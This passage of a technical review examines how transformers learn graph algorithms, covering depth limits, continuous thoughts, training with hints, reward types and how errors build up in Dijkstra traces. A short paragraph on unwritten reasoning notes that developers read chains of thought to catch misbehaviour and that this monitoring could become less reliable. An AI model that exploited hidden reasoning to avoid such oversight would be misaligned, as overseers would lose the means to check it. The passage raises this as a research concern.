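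The construction, however, uses idealised attention, and its input includes n³ blank tokens besides the table of edges, one for each combination of start, midpoint and end. A 50-node graph needs 125,000 of these blanks. MAGMA's prompts did not contain them, so the models might have had too few tokens to carry out this method, even with enough layers.

Transformers can learn a form of doubling through training. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) analysed the internal computations of transformers trained on connectivity. The vector for each node stored a set of nodes reachable from it, and successive layers merged these sets, so the range of the search could grow exponentially with the number of layers. This merging explained the computations on almost all the examples. However, the transformers had more trouble learning the task as graphs grew, and larger models did not remove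 the difficulty. Written steps may therefore also help by making a procedure easier to learn, separately from the sequential computation they add.

### Filler tokens and continuous thoughts

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, are a useful test of the argument about depth because they lengthen the text without carrying intermediate results back to the first layer. A transformer that reads a polynomial number of dots before answering has a longer input, but it still solves only problems in TC⁰. If TC⁰ is smaller than NL, a polynomial number of dots cannot replace written steps for solving directed reachability on graphs of every size.

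Filler tokens such as dots can still make a fixed stack of layers more useful by adding positions where the model can compute in parallel. In the doubling construction, each of the n³ blank tokens can check one midpoint for one pair of nodes, and another layer collects the results. An improvement from filler tokens would therefore show that the model had lacked room for parallel computation, not that it had gained sequential steps.

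A continuous thought adds sequential steps, although nobody can read it as text. The program feeds the vector from the last layer directly into the next pass instead of choosing a token. The vector can hold far more than the 17 bits of a token, including several possibilities at once.

*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) applies this to directed reachability. The prompt lists the edges, two candidate nodes and a root, and the model must identify which candidate is reachable from the root. The initial thought is the vector for the root. Each pass adds the nodes reachable by following one more edge, so a single vector represents the whole set. With root A in the worked example, the thoughts would represent {A}, then {A, B, C}, then {A, B, C, D}, and finally all five nodes. This is the simple version of breadth-first search that stores one bit per node, with the bits packed into a vector.

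A two-layer transformer can solve the problem this way in D continuous thoughts, where D is the graph's diameter in edges. The best available construction using written tokens took on the order of n² steps for n nodes, though a shorter method may exist. A follow-up paper, *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), studies how training produces these combined thoughts.

Looped transformers instead gain depth by passing their vectors through the same layers several times before writing anything. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) proves that such a model can solve reachability in 1 + ⌈log₂ D⌉ loops. For D = 32, that is six loops, one to set up the single edges and five that each double the range. The paper notes that total work doesn't shrink as much, since every loop processes the whole table.

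A trained model of this general kind did not learn the shortcut. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) trained a transformer with repeatable layers on paths of one to five edges, using five to eight internal steps. The model needed at least N steps to answer a question about N edges, and with one step fewer its accuracy dropped to chance, which suggests that it followed one edge per step. Given enough steps, it was right every time on paths of up to eight edges, but its accuracy collapsed on paths of ten. A wider model also solved paths of ten edges, so the first model's vectors were apparently too small to hold the necessary information.

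### Unwritten reasoning in ordinary language models

Most chatbots have no continuous thoughts or extra loops, but they can also do some reasoning before they write a token. How much they can do has become a safety question, because developers read chains of thought to check for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* examined how useful this monitoring remains as developers increase computation, including pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text). It describes a concern among researchers that changes in training or continued scaling could make monitoring less reliable.

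Unwritten reasoning can still improve considerably without contradicting the theorems. A model with more layers can complete longer chains in one pass, and a model with the same number of layers can learn to use them better, for instance by doubling the length of its paths at each layer instead of following one edge at a time. On graphs small enough for its depth, a better-trained model may therefore not need steps that an earlier model had to write.

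## How training on steps changes what is learned

A network can have enough layers to solve a problem without written steps and still never learn to do so. Steps in the training data may help by dividing one hard task into many that are easier to learn. How much they help depends on what each step records and whether it comes before the model needs it. Some networks have learned graph algorithms about as well from answers alone as from steps. On one very simple kind of graph, a model trained on correct paths still guesses its first move.

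### One long lesson or many short ones

If a model trains on the worked example with only the distance from A to E as the target, it has a single number to learn from, 11. To compute 11 from the edge list, it has to find that 1 + 2 is less than 4, that 3 + 5 is less than 9, and that 8 + 3 is 11. If its output is wrong, the error doesn't show which of these operations failed.

The five-line trace contains 25 distances and five node labels. The model can learn something from each of these 30 entries, but much more from some than from others.

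| Entries in the trace | Number | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Distances that change | 6 | add an edge weight and keep the smaller number |
| Distances that stay the same | 19 | keep the old value |
| Labels that involve a choice | 3 | find the unfinished node with the smallest distance |
| Labels that involve no choice | 2 | write the start node or the only node left |

The model learns the core of the algorithm from nine entries, six of which are the same operation with different numbers. A model uses the same weights for every token it writes, so practice on one update can improve all the others. Without written steps, it has to carry out successive updates in different layers, and in a standard transformer each layer has its own weights to learn.

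Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, describe the difficulty of learning from answers alone as a search. Suppose a solution needs l operations in a row, with c candidates for each, and a single wrong operation spoils the answer. A learner that gets feedback only on the answer may have to search through c^l combinations. With feedback after every operation, it needs at most c × l trials. For five operations with ten candidates each, that is 100,000 combinations compared with at most 50 trials.

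Gradient descent doesn't try combinations one by one, and the exponential figure assumes that a partly correct combination gets no credit. Bachmann and Nagarajan also note an exception that applies to many graph algorithms. If the learner is already biased towards repeating one operation at every step, there are only c possibilities. Still, they cite theoretical work by Wies and colleagues (2023) on tasks that are computationally hard to learn from final answers but become learnable when the intermediate results come before the answer.

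### What a step has to record

Training on a step teaches a short computation only if the model can work out that step from the problem and the previous state. For Dijkstra's algorithm, that state must include the current distances and which nodes are finished. It needs to include each node's predecessor only if the user wants the route as well.

The worked example shows the problem with steps that record too little. The row "0, 3, 1, 8, 11" appears twice, once after D and once after E. The algorithm must process E after the first and stop after the second, so without the labels, a model would have to count the rows above to determine the next step. The predecessor-only traces in CLRS-Text omit the distances as well.

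Recording too much is also a problem because it makes the trace longer, adds entries to copy, and gives the model irrelevant patterns to learn. This may be one reason why MAGMA's hints lowered accuracy. Bohde, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, tested a related problem in graph neural networks. At each step, the standard network for the CLRS benchmark receives the hints it predicted at the previous step and a set of vectors that carry over its memory of earlier steps. The hints already contain the complete state, so the memory should be unnecessary.

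The researchers removed it and called the result ForgetNet. They trained on inputs of up to 16 nodes, tested mostly on inputs of 64 nodes, and averaged the results over ten runs. For the algorithms below, the score is the percentage of output entries, such as predecessors, that the network gets right.

| Algorithm | With memory | ForgetNet | G-ForgetNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFS | 99.45 | 99.32 | 99.96 |
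| DFS | 30.33 | 97.12 | 74.31 |
| Dijkstra | 96.78 | 98.32 | 99.14 |
| Floyd-Warshall | 53.00 | 38.14 | 56.32 |
| Prim | 92.35 | 94.14 | 95.19 |

Removing the memory, as ForgetNet does, improved results on 23 of the 30 algorithms, and DFS went from mostly wrong to almost entirely right. Floyd-Warshall got worse. Bohde and colleagues attribute this to early training, when the network's predicted states are poor and, without memory, it has to learn each later step from a faulty starting point. G-ForgetNet therefore adds a gate that lets memory through and a penalty that pushes the gate to close as training goes on. It beat the standard network on all 30 algorithms, but its gain on DFS was about a third smaller than ForgetNet's.

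A language model can't forget in this way, because all its earlier text stays in its context. A complete state lets the model ignore the older rows but doesn't force it to.

### The dispute over hints

When Veličković and colleagues introduced the CLRS benchmark, they called hints fundamental to progress and saw them as a compromise between two other ways to train. A network that learns only from inputs and outputs often fails on larger inputs. Separate networks for each small operation can generalise perfectly, but they are hard to reuse on a new problem that nobody knows how to break down. Training with hints teaches a single network the breakdown, and that network can later work without hints. Even so, the best network in the original experiments averaged only about 51% on inputs four times as large as those in training.

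*Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2023) argues that hints can limit a network. People have to design them separately for each algorithm, and a design that suits one type of network may not suit another. Training on hints also leads a network to learn a sequential method when it could do much of the work in parallel. In the paper's sorting experiment, a network trained without hints reached almost all of its final answer in the first few steps, while the network trained with hints changed its answer gradually.

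Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also thought earlier comparisons had been unfair to networks trained without hints. A hint-trained network turns its internal vectors into a prediction at each step and feeds that prediction into the next step. The usual no-hint network skips this stage. They restored it but let the network learn what to output there, and they removed the nodes' position numbers from tasks that don't need them.

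The table compares their improved network with three others. "Ordinary hints" means training to predict each intermediate state. Hint-ReLIC is Bevilacqua and colleagues' method for making better use of hints. All scores are for 64-node inputs.

| Algorithm | No hints, usual | No hints, improved | Ordinary hints | Hint-ReLIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFS | 99.89 | 99.95 | 99.64 | 99.00 |
| DFS | 33.94 | 34.52 | 39.71 | – |
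| Dijkstra | 95.01 | 96.97 | 93.41 | 97.74 |
| Floyd-Warshall | 40.80 | 42.16 | 46.51 | 72.23 |
| Prim | 85.33 | 85.70 | 87.64 | 87.97 |

The improved no-hint network beat training with ordinary hints on 14 of 18 algorithms. That count somewhat overstates its advantage, because four of the wins are for sorting algorithms, which are the same task without hints and share a single score of 90.67%. All four losses are on graph algorithms: DFS, Floyd-Warshall, Prim's algorithm and Bellman-Ford. The usual no-hint network also beat training with ordinary hints on 12 of the 18, though often by less than the variation between runs.

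Hint-ReLIC instead uses hints to teach the network which parts of the input to ignore. Most of the input has no effect on any one step, so many different inputs lead to the same next step. When Dijkstra's algorithm processes A in the worked example, it sets B to 4 and C to 1, and it would do the same if the graph had an extra node attached to E. Bevilacqua and colleagues construct such enlarged inputs and train the network to represent that step the same way for the original and enlarged versions. This should help the network on larger graphs.

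The method beat the usual no-hint network on 15 of 17 algorithms. It also beat Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's improved version on 9 of 11 graph algorithms, with the largest lead on Floyd-Warshall. That comparison leaves out DFS, on which Bevilacqua and colleagues had reached a perfect score with a simpler technique. The best sorting result came without hints. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova used a similar idea, training the network to treat lists alike if their elements have the same relative order, and reached 98.74%.

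Ordinary hint prediction is a weak way to use intermediate steps, and its scores are a poor measure of how much a model could learn from them. The clearest case is DFS, where training with ordinary hints scored 40% in these experiments, hardly more than training without hints. ForgetNet reached 97% by training on hints without the extra memory.

The improved no-hint network still computes in steps before it answers. On graph problems it updates its vectors five times per node, or 320 times for a 64-node graph. It has all the sequential computation it needs and lacks only the labels for what each step should contain. A language model that has to answer immediately lacks both the computation and the labels, so the success of no-hint graph networks doesn't suggest that such a model could do without written steps.

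### Language models trained on CLRS traces

*The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* trained a single language model, Google's Gemma 2B, on all 30 algorithms, using text that gave the problem, the step-by-step trace and the answer. The researchers generated 10,000 examples for each problem size and chose sizes whose traces would fit in the model's limited context.

| Algorithm | Training sizes (nodes) |
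|---|---|
| BFS | 4, 5, 10, 11, 12, 15, 19, 23, 28, 31 |
| DFS | 4, 5, 10, 11, 12, 15, 19, 23 |
| Dijkstra, Prim | 4, 5, 10, 11, 12, 15, 19, 23, 28 |
| Floyd-Warshall | 4, 5, 10 |

Because there are gaps between the training sizes, the model can be tested on sizes within those gaps as well as on larger ones. The model attempted five new sets of 125 problems at each size up to 64 that fit in the context. It had to write the trace itself, and its final answer had to match the reference exactly.

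The models "barely extrapolate at all" beyond the problem sizes they were trained on. A second version of Gemma was trained with randomised positions, which expose a model to larger position numbers than its training texts would otherwise contain. It did better on unseen sizes, but the benefit faded quickly as problems grew. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose model of the time, was given two solved examples and no special training, and it did worse than the trained Gemma models.

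The paper contrasts this with graph networks, which can handle inputs four times as large as those in training, and suggests that writing an answer one token at a time may be the cause. Part of the contrast comes from the scoring. Graph networks get credit for each correct predecessor, while Gemma gets credit only if the whole list is right. Under Gemma's rule, the standard graph network's 96.78% for Dijkstra's algorithm would fall to about 12% on 64-node graphs if its errors were independent.

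Larger graphs may also have been harder because the traces leave out distances, and longer routes take more work to add up. No version of Gemma was trained on answers alone, so it's unclear whether the traces helped. But the experiment does show that training on many correct traces isn't enough for a model to learn a procedure that works at any size.

### How a correct path can hide the lesson

Bachmann and Nagarajan found a task in which step-by-step training fails even on graphs of the same size as those in training. A path-star graph has a start node with several arms of equal length. The goal is the last node of one arm, and the model has to write the path from the start to the goal. In the small example below, the start is 7, the goal is 8, and the edges point away from the start:

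> 2→9, 7→5, 1→8, 7→2, 9→4, 5→1

One arm runs 7, 2, 9, 4 and the other runs 7, 5, 1, 8, and the correct answer is 7, 5, 1, 8. During training, the model receives the correct path so far and predicts the next node.

| Correct path so far | Next node | Easiest way to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | trace the path back from the goal: 8, 1, 5 |
| 7, 5 | 1 | look up the edge that leaves 5 |
| 7, 5, 1 | 8 | look up the edge that leaves 1 |

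Only the choice of 5 requires the model to find which arm leads to the goal. Once the model has learned to look up the next edge, it can predict every later node without considering the goal. Those nodes then provide no further training signal, so the model has to learn the multi-step search behind the first choice from a single target node. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the edge-lookup shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

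A small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which isn't a transformer, were each trained on 200,000 examples. All three did no better than picking an arm at random. The scores below are the percentages of answers GPT-2 Large got right. The arms have five nodes, counting the start, except in the last column, where they have 20.

| Training target | 2 arms | 5 arms | 10 arms | 20 arms | 2 long arms |
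|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path from start to goal | 48.9 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 | 49.2 |
| First node after the start only | 50.2 | 18.9 | 10.4 | 4.5 | 50.4 |
| Path from goal to start | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Whole path, earlier nodes hidden | 99.9 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

To check that the models had learned the shortcut, the researchers gave them a random first node. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models followed the arm starting at that node to its end at least 96% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. The only thing they had failed to learn was which arm to take.

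The model also fails when the first node is the entire answer, so the shortcut must remove the help from training on the other nodes rather than make the first choice harder. Learning that choice is then as hard as learning from an answer alone.

Reversing the path solves the problem, because every node on an arm has only one edge leading back towards the start, so each step is a single lookup from the previous node. Hiding the earlier nodes also works on some graphs, because the model has to predict the whole path from the edge list and can't just follow the last correct node. In one such run, the model learned the nodes nearest the goal first, then those progressively closer to the start.

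In graph algorithms, each step has to come before whatever depends on it. A Dijkstra trace is ordered this way because each row follows from the rows above, but a bare route is not. In the worked example, the shortest route from A to E begins with C, but A also has an edge to B. A model that writes only the route has to choose between B and C before it has compared any distances. If it writes the trace first, with predecessors, it can find the route by following them back from E.

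Bachmann and Nagarajan didn't test models larger than GPT-2 Large, and they note that a model already trained on step-by-step path-finding might succeed. They also conjecture that the same failure affects tasks such as story writing, where an author has to plan the ending before the beginning, but they have no experiment to support this.

### Making the first choice learnable

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, showed that small changes to the training data or the training target make the task learnable. The models were tiny transformers with eight layers, each trained from scratch on 100 million newly generated examples. With the original kind of training they still failed, even on graphs of just nine nodes. They succeeded on small graphs after any of these changes:

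- hiding or replacing some of the earlier correct nodes;
- training the model to rank all the remaining nodes on the path, not just predict the next one;
- sometimes naming a nearer node on the arm as the goal;
- mixing arms of different lengths;
- training on trees with extra branches, then testing on ordinary path-stars.

According to Frydenlund, all of these changes help because they give the model easier versions of the first choice. In the small example, if the goal is 5, the model only has to recognise it as a neighbour of the start. If the goal is 1, it has to go back one edge, and if the goal is 8, two edges. The model can learn these in order of difficulty. Most of the changes leave the shortcut available for many of the training tokens, so the shortcut alone can't explain the failure to learn. The model fails on the original task because that task has no easier versions of the first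 choice to learn from.

The order of the edges also contributes to the difficulty. Each position can draw only on earlier text, so the model needs different methods depending on which of two connected edges comes first. When Frydenlund listed each arm's edges in order, still mixed with edges from the other arms, the models could learn the original task.

None of the changes worked reliably as graphs grew, even though the largest graphs had only five arms of 15 nodes each. Improvement can also depend on details of the set-up. Naming nearer goals worked well with fresh examples and few node labels, but it succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs under Bachmann and Nagarajan's conditions.

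Some of Frydenlund's scratchpads failed too, because they left out steps the model needed. In one design, the model had to list the first and last node of every arm before it wrote the path, and only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. The models learned which nodes were first and which were last, and could put one of the two groups in order, but they couldn't match each first node with its last node. Matching them required the nodes in between, which the scratchpad skipped. Writing the path backwards, by contrast, was trivial to learn.

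*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, by Saparov and colleagues, used more varied graphs with the same kind of transformer and had more success. Frydenlund attributes the success to the variety, which supplied easier cases along with hard ones. Well-chosen steps can make a search learnable, but larger graphs remained difficult even with a scratchpad that wrote out a depth-first search.

Other researchers have changed the training target to make the model look further ahead. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) compared ordinary training with training to predict two tokens at once. On a star graph with two arms of three nodes, a two-layer transformer trained to predict two tokens learned to work backwards from the goal. An eight-layer model showed the same attention pattern on larger stars. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*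 (2025) trained models to predict their own next internal vector as well as the next token. These models solved path-star graphs of every size tested, while several methods that predict extra tokens did not.

### Rewards for steps and rewards for answers

In all the training described so far, a program supplies the correct text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scoring rule assigns rewards, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward scores each step.

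Of the two faulty Dijkstra runs, an outcome reward gives no credit to the one that missed a route, even for its correct steps, and full credit to the one with the addition slip. A process reward would penalize the mistake in the second row of each run.

Outcome rewards also depend on the model sometimes being right. If it solves a problem 1% of the time and writes eight replies, all eight will be wrong in 92% of cases, and they will all get the same reward even if some are better than others. Process rewards can still favour a reply that goes wrong late over one that goes wrong at once. But they require a reliable way to judge each step, and comparing steps with a single reference trace can mark a valid step as wrong if it breaks a tie differently.

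Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Graph Reasoning Process Makes LLMs More Generalized Reasoners*, trained such a judge, GraphPRM. Its training data came partly from graph algorithms, which can produce correct steps automatically, and partly from a tree search that explores different ways to continue a partial solution. The team used the judge to choose among a model's replies and to select preferred replies for further training. It improved Qwen2.5-7B's performance by 9% across 13 graph tasks and also helped with mathematics problems.

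Labels from a tree search partly share the weakness of outcome rewards. If the search rates a step by how often its continuations reach the right answer, it could give the addition slip a good rating, because the final distances are still correct.

*G1* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers. The training set contained 100,000 problems covering 50 graph tasks, all based on real-world networks. The trained model with 3 billion parameters outperformed the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the paper's test, and the trained models also improved on tasks and ways of describing graphs that they hadn't seen in training. Checking answers with a program was therefore enough to produce large gains, without labels for individual steps.

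These results don't show which kind of reward works better, because the two projects used different training data, methods and tests. A fair comparison would train the same model on the same problems with each reward and measure both its final answers and its steps.

The path-star task suggests why letting a model write steps may matter more than the type of reward. If the model can write only the path, an outcome reward mostly reflects whether its first node was right, and GPT-2 Large couldn't learn the task from that node alone. If the model can write other text first, it may happen to trace the path back from the goal, and a reward for the correct answer would then make that method more likely.

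## How errors build up along a trace

A model may have learned every step of an algorithm and still fail to run it correctly, because it has to get all the steps right. If it gets 99% of single steps right and errors are independent, about 37% of its 100-step traces will be free of errors. Real runs often end better than this calculation predicts, partly because errors cluster in a few problems and partly because some errors don't affect the final answer.

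### The simplest model

The probability that a whole trace is correct is a product. It is the probability that the first step is correct, times the probability that the second is correct given a correct first, and so on. If all these probabilities have the same value p, a trace of T steps is correct with probability

> P(all T steps correct) = pᵀ

Every factor is conditional on the earlier steps being correct, so a model's behavior after a mistake doesn't affect its share of perfect traces, though it can affect the final answer.

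| Step accuracy p | 5 steps | 25 steps | 100 steps | Length at which half the traces fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 7% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 95% | 78% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 97.5% | 90% | 693 steps |

The last column uses a formula from Sinha and colleagues, ln(s)/ln(p), for the length at which the success rate falls to s. For s = 50% and small error rates, this is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors can complete traces ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues argue that small gains in single-step accuracy can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete, even though such gains can look like slowing progress on short tests.

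The formula treats all steps and all problems as equally hard. If difficulty varies within a trace, it slightly overestimates the share of perfect traces. Two steps with accuracies of 100% and 80% both succeed 80% of the time, but the formula predicts 81% from their average of 90%. It can greatly underestimate the share when difficulty varies between problems. If a model makes no errors on half the graphs and gets 80% of steps right on the other half, its average is again 90%. The formula then predicts that 35% of ten-step traces will be perfect, but the true share is 55%.

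Average step accuracy p only loosely constrains the share of traces that contain no errors. If we assume nothing about how errors are distributed, that share must lie between 1 − T(1 − p) and p for traces of length T. It is lowest when no trace contains more than one error, and highest when every step is wrong in each trace that contains an error. For 25 steps at 97% accuracy, the range runs from 25% to 97%, while pᵀ, which assumes independent errors, gives 47%.

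In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) criticise an argument they attribute to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which uses the formula to conclude that long outputs are almost certain to fail because every token carries the same risk of error. They reply that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant text, and that the others become easier to predict as text accumulates. Their paper combines existing results and adds no measurements, but the distinction between these two kinds of token suits graph traces, where many entries only repeat an old distance. Arbuzov and colleagues also suggest that the number of difficult tokens may stop growing in long outputs. That can't happen in a Dijkstra trace, because each additional node requires another choice.

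### Predictions and results for six algorithms

Podstawski's June 2026 experiment provides real runs to compare with the formula. The two models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, are tiny by current standards. Podstawski trained each one separately for each algorithm, on about 22,000 single actions from 900 graphs, and tested it on 150 new graphs of 20 to 30 nodes. An outside program applied each action the model output.

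The pᵀ columns below give the prediction for a run of average length, which is 24.47 steps for Prim's and Borůvka's algorithms and 25.47 for the others. The results next to them are final-answer accuracies, so a run can count as correct even if some of its actions differed from the reference. All figures are percentages.

| Algorithm | Llama, steps | Llama, pᵀ | Llama, final answers | Qwen, steps | Qwen, pᵀ | Qwen, final answers |
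|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFS | 99.90 | 97 | 97.33 | 96.99 | 46 | 95.33 |
| DFS | 99.84 | 96 | 96.00 | 96.96 | 46 | 94.00 |
| Colouring | 98.77 | 73 | 80.00 | 99.24 | 82 | 86.00 |
| Borůvka | 92.70 | 16 | 21.33 | 92.92 | 17 | 25.33 |
| Prim | 93.90 | 21 | 41.33 | 87.74 | 4 | 14.67 |
| Dijkstra | 83.54 | 1 | 13.33 | 86.68 | 3 | 17.33 |

The formula is almost exact for Llama on BFS and DFS. In the other cases, the models did better than the formula predicted, and the difference is largest for Qwen on BFS and DFS.

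Qwen's errors on BFS were concentrated in very few graphs. In the teacher-forced test it chose about 115 wrong actions across the 150 graphs. The model always writes its most probable token, and its prompt contains only the graph and the current state, so it always gives the same reply to the same graph and state. If it chose a wrong action on a graph in the teacher-forced test, its free run on that graph must also have departed from the correct trace. Only seven free runs ended with a wrong order of visits. If those were the only runs that departed from the correct trace, the seven graphs averaged about 16 wrong actions each, out of roughly 25.

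Podstawski doesn't say what was special about these graphs, but their descriptions may have been too long. The limit for BFS and DFS was 1,024 tokens, and Qwen's tokenizer splits every number into single digits, while Llama's keeps up to three digits together. The same graph therefore takes more tokens for Qwen, and part of its description may have been cut off.

The next table shows where runs went wrong. Prefix survival is a percentage averaged over all positions in the trace, and corrections are the average number per graph.

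| Algorithm | Llama, prefix survival | Llama, first error | Llama, corrections | Qwen, prefix survival | Qwen, first error | Qwen, corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFS | 97.78 | 10.25 | 0.03 | 94.30 | 6.63 | 0.77 |
| DFS | 96.95 | 17.00 | 0.04 | 93.85 | 6.89 | 0.77 |
| Colouring | 92.29 | 23.57 | 0.31 | 93.85 | 21.67 | 0.19 |
| Borůvka | 73.10 | 20.74 | 1.79 | 70.43 | 20.03 | 1.73 |
| Prim | 61.36 | 15.32 | 1.49 | 42.43 | 12.28 | 3.00 |
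| Dijkstra | 15.47 | 4.46 | 4.19 | 18.28 | 4.29 | 3.39 |

For Dijkstra's algorithm, the formula's 1% is a reasonable estimate of the share of Llama's traces that are perfect. A run whose first error comes between steps 4 and 5 stays correct for about 14% of its length. Since runs stayed correct for 15.47% of their length on average, only about 2% to 4% of them could have been free of errors. Yet 13.33% of runs ended with the right distances, so most of the successful runs must have departed from the reference at some step. Some of these departures were probably harmless choices between nodes at equal distances.

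Errors also weren't spread evenly along the traces. If the error rate were constant, the first mistake in Llama's faulty Dijkstra runs would come around step 6 on average, but it came earlier. In Borůvka's algorithm, it would come around step 9, but it came around step 21. Early Dijkstra steps probably involve more work because most distances are still infinite and each new node provides first distance estimates for many others. Late steps in Borůvka's algorithm may be harder because the model has to find the lightest edge leaving a large group of nodes.

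Without the special training, neither model completed a single run, with or without a chain of thought. This is only weak evidence that the models handle individual steps badly, because even a model that got each step right 70% of the time, with independent errors, would complete a 25-step run only about once in 7,500 attempts.

### Why weighted algorithms suffer more

To explain the poor results on weighted graphs, Podstawski points to repeated comparisons of numbers and to states in which one wrong value can affect many later decisions. Trace length can't explain these results, because all six algorithms take about 25 steps.

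Algorithms also differ in how much work each step takes. In BFS, the model lists the unseen neighbours of one node, and in colouring it only has to pick a colour that none of the node's neighbours has. In Prim's algorithm, it has to find the lightest edge that leads out of the tree. A Dijkstra action includes the next node and every distance that this node shortens. If an action requires five operations and the model gets each right 96.5% of the time, it gets the whole action right only 84% of the time, which is about Llama's score. Low step accuracy can therefore reflect large steps as well as poor execution.

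Some mistakes also spread further than others. In graph colouring, a wrong colour restricts the choices for neighbouring nodes but may not affect the rest of the graph. In Dijkstra's algorithm, a distance that is too long can enter the sums for every node beyond it. Prim's and Borůvka's algorithms are less fragile, since a wrong edge often changes little else. Llama's answers on both matched the reference on about 95% of edges, or all but one or two per tree, but under exact matching a single different edge makes the answer wrong.

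Weights are only part of the explanation. Llama did almost twice as well on Prim's algorithm as on Borůvka's, although both build minimum spanning trees. Podstawski suggests that the format of the actions, the description of the state and the rule for breaking ties may all contribute, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

### Longer procedures and more distant values

Panda and colleagues varied the length of the procedure directly, using arithmetic instead of graphs. Their prompts spell out every operation, such as adding the third and fifth values, so a model doesn't have to choose an algorithm. Across 15 models and 55,000 problems, average final-answer accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step procedures.

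If every step were equally reliable, 63% accuracy at five steps would imply 91% accuracy per step and only 0.02% at 95 steps. The actual accuracy at 95 steps is far higher because the average combines strong and weak models and easy and hard operations. Accuracy was about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. The long procedures that models completed were presumably the easier ones, attempted by the better models.

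The share of replies without a readable answer rose by about 25 percentage points, which accounts for more than half of the fall. Some of those replies would have been wrong anyway, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from faulty calculation.

For the ten models that usually showed their work, the share of each procedure completed correctly before the first error fell from 89% in the shortest procedures to 28% in the longest. A constant accuracy of 96.5% per step would produce almost the same fall, from 90% to 28%, because longer procedures offer more chances to make an error. The decline therefore doesn't show that the models became worse at single steps, although combining results from different models could hide such a change.

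Mistakes in keeping track of the procedure, such as using the wrong earlier value or skipping a step, rose from 22.5% to 36.3% of first errors. Final-answer accuracy dropped from 60% on the shortest procedures to 34% on the longest even when every intermediate value stayed below 100, so large numbers weren't the only difficulty.

Accuracy also fell when a step needed values from further back. Panda and colleagues report a drop of 23.85 percentage points as the maximum distance back increased from one step to seven. In their breakdown for the ten models that write out their steps, the drop was smaller, from 32.4% to 22.1%. Using a wrong earlier value accounted for 15% of first errors at a distance of one step and 22% to 26% at larger distances. A Dijkstra trace requires similar lookups, because the model has to find edge weights in the prompt while the rows of graph distances accumulate below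 it.

The largest models made far fewer step errors. DeepSeek-V3.2 got every step right in 95.1% of the traces available for checking, and Kimi-K2.5 did so in 97.5%. Those traces cover only procedures with the shortest lookups.

### Whether one error leads to another

In the missed-route run of Dijkstra's algorithm, the later rows were wrong only because they used a wrong distance. An earlier mistake can also make the model itself less accurate, for example by producing a state unlike any in its training data.

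Language models train on correct earlier text but later have to continue from their own output, a general problem that researchers call exposure bias. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, reflects the average error per step but misses the errors that accumulate when the model generates text freely. Teacher-forced step accuracy also misses these accumulated errors.

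Podstawski's results can't show how large this effect is, because the experiment scores actions only against the reference. To measure it, a tester would have to judge each action by whether it is right for the state the model has actually reached, then compare the success rate in faulty states with that in correct ones.

Sinha and colleagues isolate an effect of earlier errors with a running-sum test, in which the model looks up one number per turn and adds it to a total. Almost all the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best in the main test, Qwen3-32B without thinking, had made an error in more than half of its runs. The models made almost no errors when looking up values and adding pairs of numbers were tested separately, but accuracy slowly declined once they had to carry a total from turn to turn.

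Wrong totals in the history lowered accuracy further, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a language model learns to continue text with what seems most likely, and a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long but correct history almost perfectly, but still did worse after errors.

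Qwen3 models with thinking switched on didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct results instead of likely continuations. Their context also included only the earlier answers, without the reasoning behind them, and their new reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, so the wrong totals may have had no effect because the models didn't use them. A model running Dijkstra's algorithm could avoid relying on earlier rows only by recomputing them from the edge list, which takes more text as the trace grows.

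Asking models to recheck their previous total helped Gemma 3 models in early turns, but the checks filled the available context and accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models barely benefited and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Deleting old turns worked better, and the less history a model had in its context, the longer it kept the sum correct. This works because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns. A Dijkstra trace with a complete state has the same property, so a program could delete all but the latest row if it kept the edge list and the record of finished nodes. This would remove the mistakes in earlier rows, but a wrong distance in the latest row would remain.

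### Keeping the state outside the model

An outside program like Podstawski's prevents copying errors because it writes the next state, so distances and the record of visited nodes can't be lost between rows. The model can still choose a wrong action, and the program will apply it. In the Dijkstra task the model also has to supply the new distances, so arithmetic errors remain possible. If the program computed those distances, the model would only have to choose the node.

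The benefit of the outside program is unknown, because Podstawski didn't test the same models without one. But the low scores on weighted algorithms show that reliable storage isn't enough.

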